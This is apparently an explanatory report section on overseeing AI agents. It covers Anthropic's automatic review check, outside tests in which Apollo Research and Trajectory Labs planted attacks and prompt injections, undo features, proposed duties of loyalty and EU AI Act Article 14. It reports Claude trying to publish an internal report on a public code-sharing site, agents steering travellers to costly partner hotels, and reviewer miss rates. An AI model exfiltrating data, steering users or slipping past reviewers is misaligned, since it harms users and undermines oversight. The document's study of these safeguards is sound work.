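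Some of the bias may also work against automatic review, because it lets an agent work longer without interruption and so gives it more chances to do harm in each session. But Anthropic collected the data, chose the grading method and published the results in a post promoting automatic review. The comparison is useful mainly because it involves real projects and agrees with the experiment, but it can't establish how much harm automatic review prevents. Anthropic could have measured that when it made automatic review the default in August, by switching accounts in random order and comparing those that had switched with those still waiting.

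### Rules for the reviewer

One objection is that the reviewer also follows rules the user has not read, so a user who relies on the check still depends on unseen instructions. Anthropic decides which data count as confidential and which destinations count as trusted, and it can change those rules at any time.

Fixed limits partly address the problem of unread instructions, because a user can learn a few limits without reading everything else. Anthropic designed its automatic mode check never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. To do so, a user must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do.

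Software still has to judge what counts as secret and what counts as outside, and it can misjudge both. Limits that need no judgement are more dependable. If the traveller gives the agent a prepaid card with $4,000 on it, the agent can't spend $4,500 on that card, whatever instructions it receives. The same principle applies to stopping an agent. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that Singapore's regulator recommends running stop controls on a separate system that the agent can't tamper with.

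Outside testing lets people judge the reviewer by its results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, planted attacks in records of real coding work and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the reviewer. On a second set of attacks Anthropic never saw, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets, it missed 7%, down from 12%. Apollo designed the attacks to be difficult, so the share missed in ordinary use may be very different.

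Another outside test provides little evidence of how much automatic review helps, because the models resisted almost all the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks using planted instructions ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review. With no permission checks at all, the success rate still averaged only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720.

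The ability to undo an action helps even if everyone has misunderstood the rules, because the user can judge the result. Bengio and colleagues describe a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions into bundles that the user can reverse together. This would work for edited files and hotel bookings with free cancellation, but it can't recall an email or recover every lost file.

The user also has to know that something needs undoing. A traveller steered to an expensive partner hotel could cancel the booking within the deadline, but has no reason to without knowing about the steering. Automatic review is unlikely to help, because the traveller did ask the agent to book a hotel in London.

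### Duties of loyalty

A *duty of loyalty* is a legal obligation to act in another person's interests and to avoid hidden conflicts of interest. Lawyers owe one to their clients. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) proposes that the US Congress impose this duty on companies that develop or deploy agents. It would fall on the companies rather than the agents because software is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages.

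Under their proposal, companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent and get the user's approval for certain high-stakes actions. They could not steer users towards partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests. They could use the data an agent gathers only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to other uses. One example in the proposal is a travel agent that books an expensive affiliated hotel without mentioning cheaper and better-reviewed ones.

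The ban on harmful steering would add the most protection. It would cover what the agent leaves out as well as what it does, and would apply whether or not the traveller reads anything. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* similarly treats an agent and the company running it as one system, whose instructions and tools should all serve the customer. The rules on disclosure and data are weaker because they partly depend on users reading a notice or understanding a request for consent. Genasci Smith and colleagues themselves argue that disclosure works only for people with the time, attention and skill to evaluate it.

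"Materially" would be hard to define. A court or regulator would have to set the limit, since a partner hotel that costs £5 more might be acceptable but one that costs £60 more might not. Enforcement would be harder still, because few travellers would notice a $30 overcharge and hardly anyone would sue over it. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore also want companies to report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission. Steering might never appear in those reports unless an inspector had access to the instructions.

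The case for the duty rests on legal principle rather than measured results. The proposal would also start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, so a travel app might not be covered for years. Congress had passed no general law on agents by August 2026. A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner would create a register of agent providers and forbid agents from benefiting a provider at the user's expense, but its future was uncertain.

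### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to *automation bias* (the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much), interpret the system's output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to interrupt the system, for example with a stop button. Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action, and the overseer need not be the customer.

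As Bengio and colleagues note, the article covers only high-risk systems. These include AI used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. An agent that books a holiday would almost certainly fall outside these categories. Genasci Smith and colleagues object that categories fixed in advance miss harms such as steering customers towards higher fees.

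Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

There is no evidence of the design rule's effects. The rule addresses two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions fairly directly, since a stop button gives an overseer causal power and an interpretable output gives epistemic access. It is less clear how a design rule could keep a tired person attentive. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such frameworks say little about whether overseers can realistically do what the rules expect of them. Regulators could test this by requiring companies to plant dangerous actions and report how many their overseers stop.

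### Choices to leave with the user

Some decisions should still go to the user. Singapore's framework for agents, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has marked as off limits. Anthropic advises programmers to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when its automatic check is running. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

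Asking users less often should make each prompt more worth reading. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, and a check passes nine of the dangerous ones and 41 safe ones on to the user. The user then sees 50 prompts instead of 1,000, and 18% of them are dangerous instead of 1%. That gives users more reason to read carefully, and they are less used to approving prompts without reading them.

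Asking users less often doesn't guarantee good answers, however. Yan's participants approved almost half of the overreaching actions that a model referred to them. Software should refuse actions it can confidently identify as harmful and ask users only about personal choices, such as whether a non-refundable room is worth the saving.

Users can also oversee an agent without answering prompts. Bengio and colleagues cite research by Anthropic in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted their agents more often. A traveller might let the agent search on its own, stop it after noticing that the dates are wrong, and approve or refuse the booking before it pays for a room that can't be cancelled.
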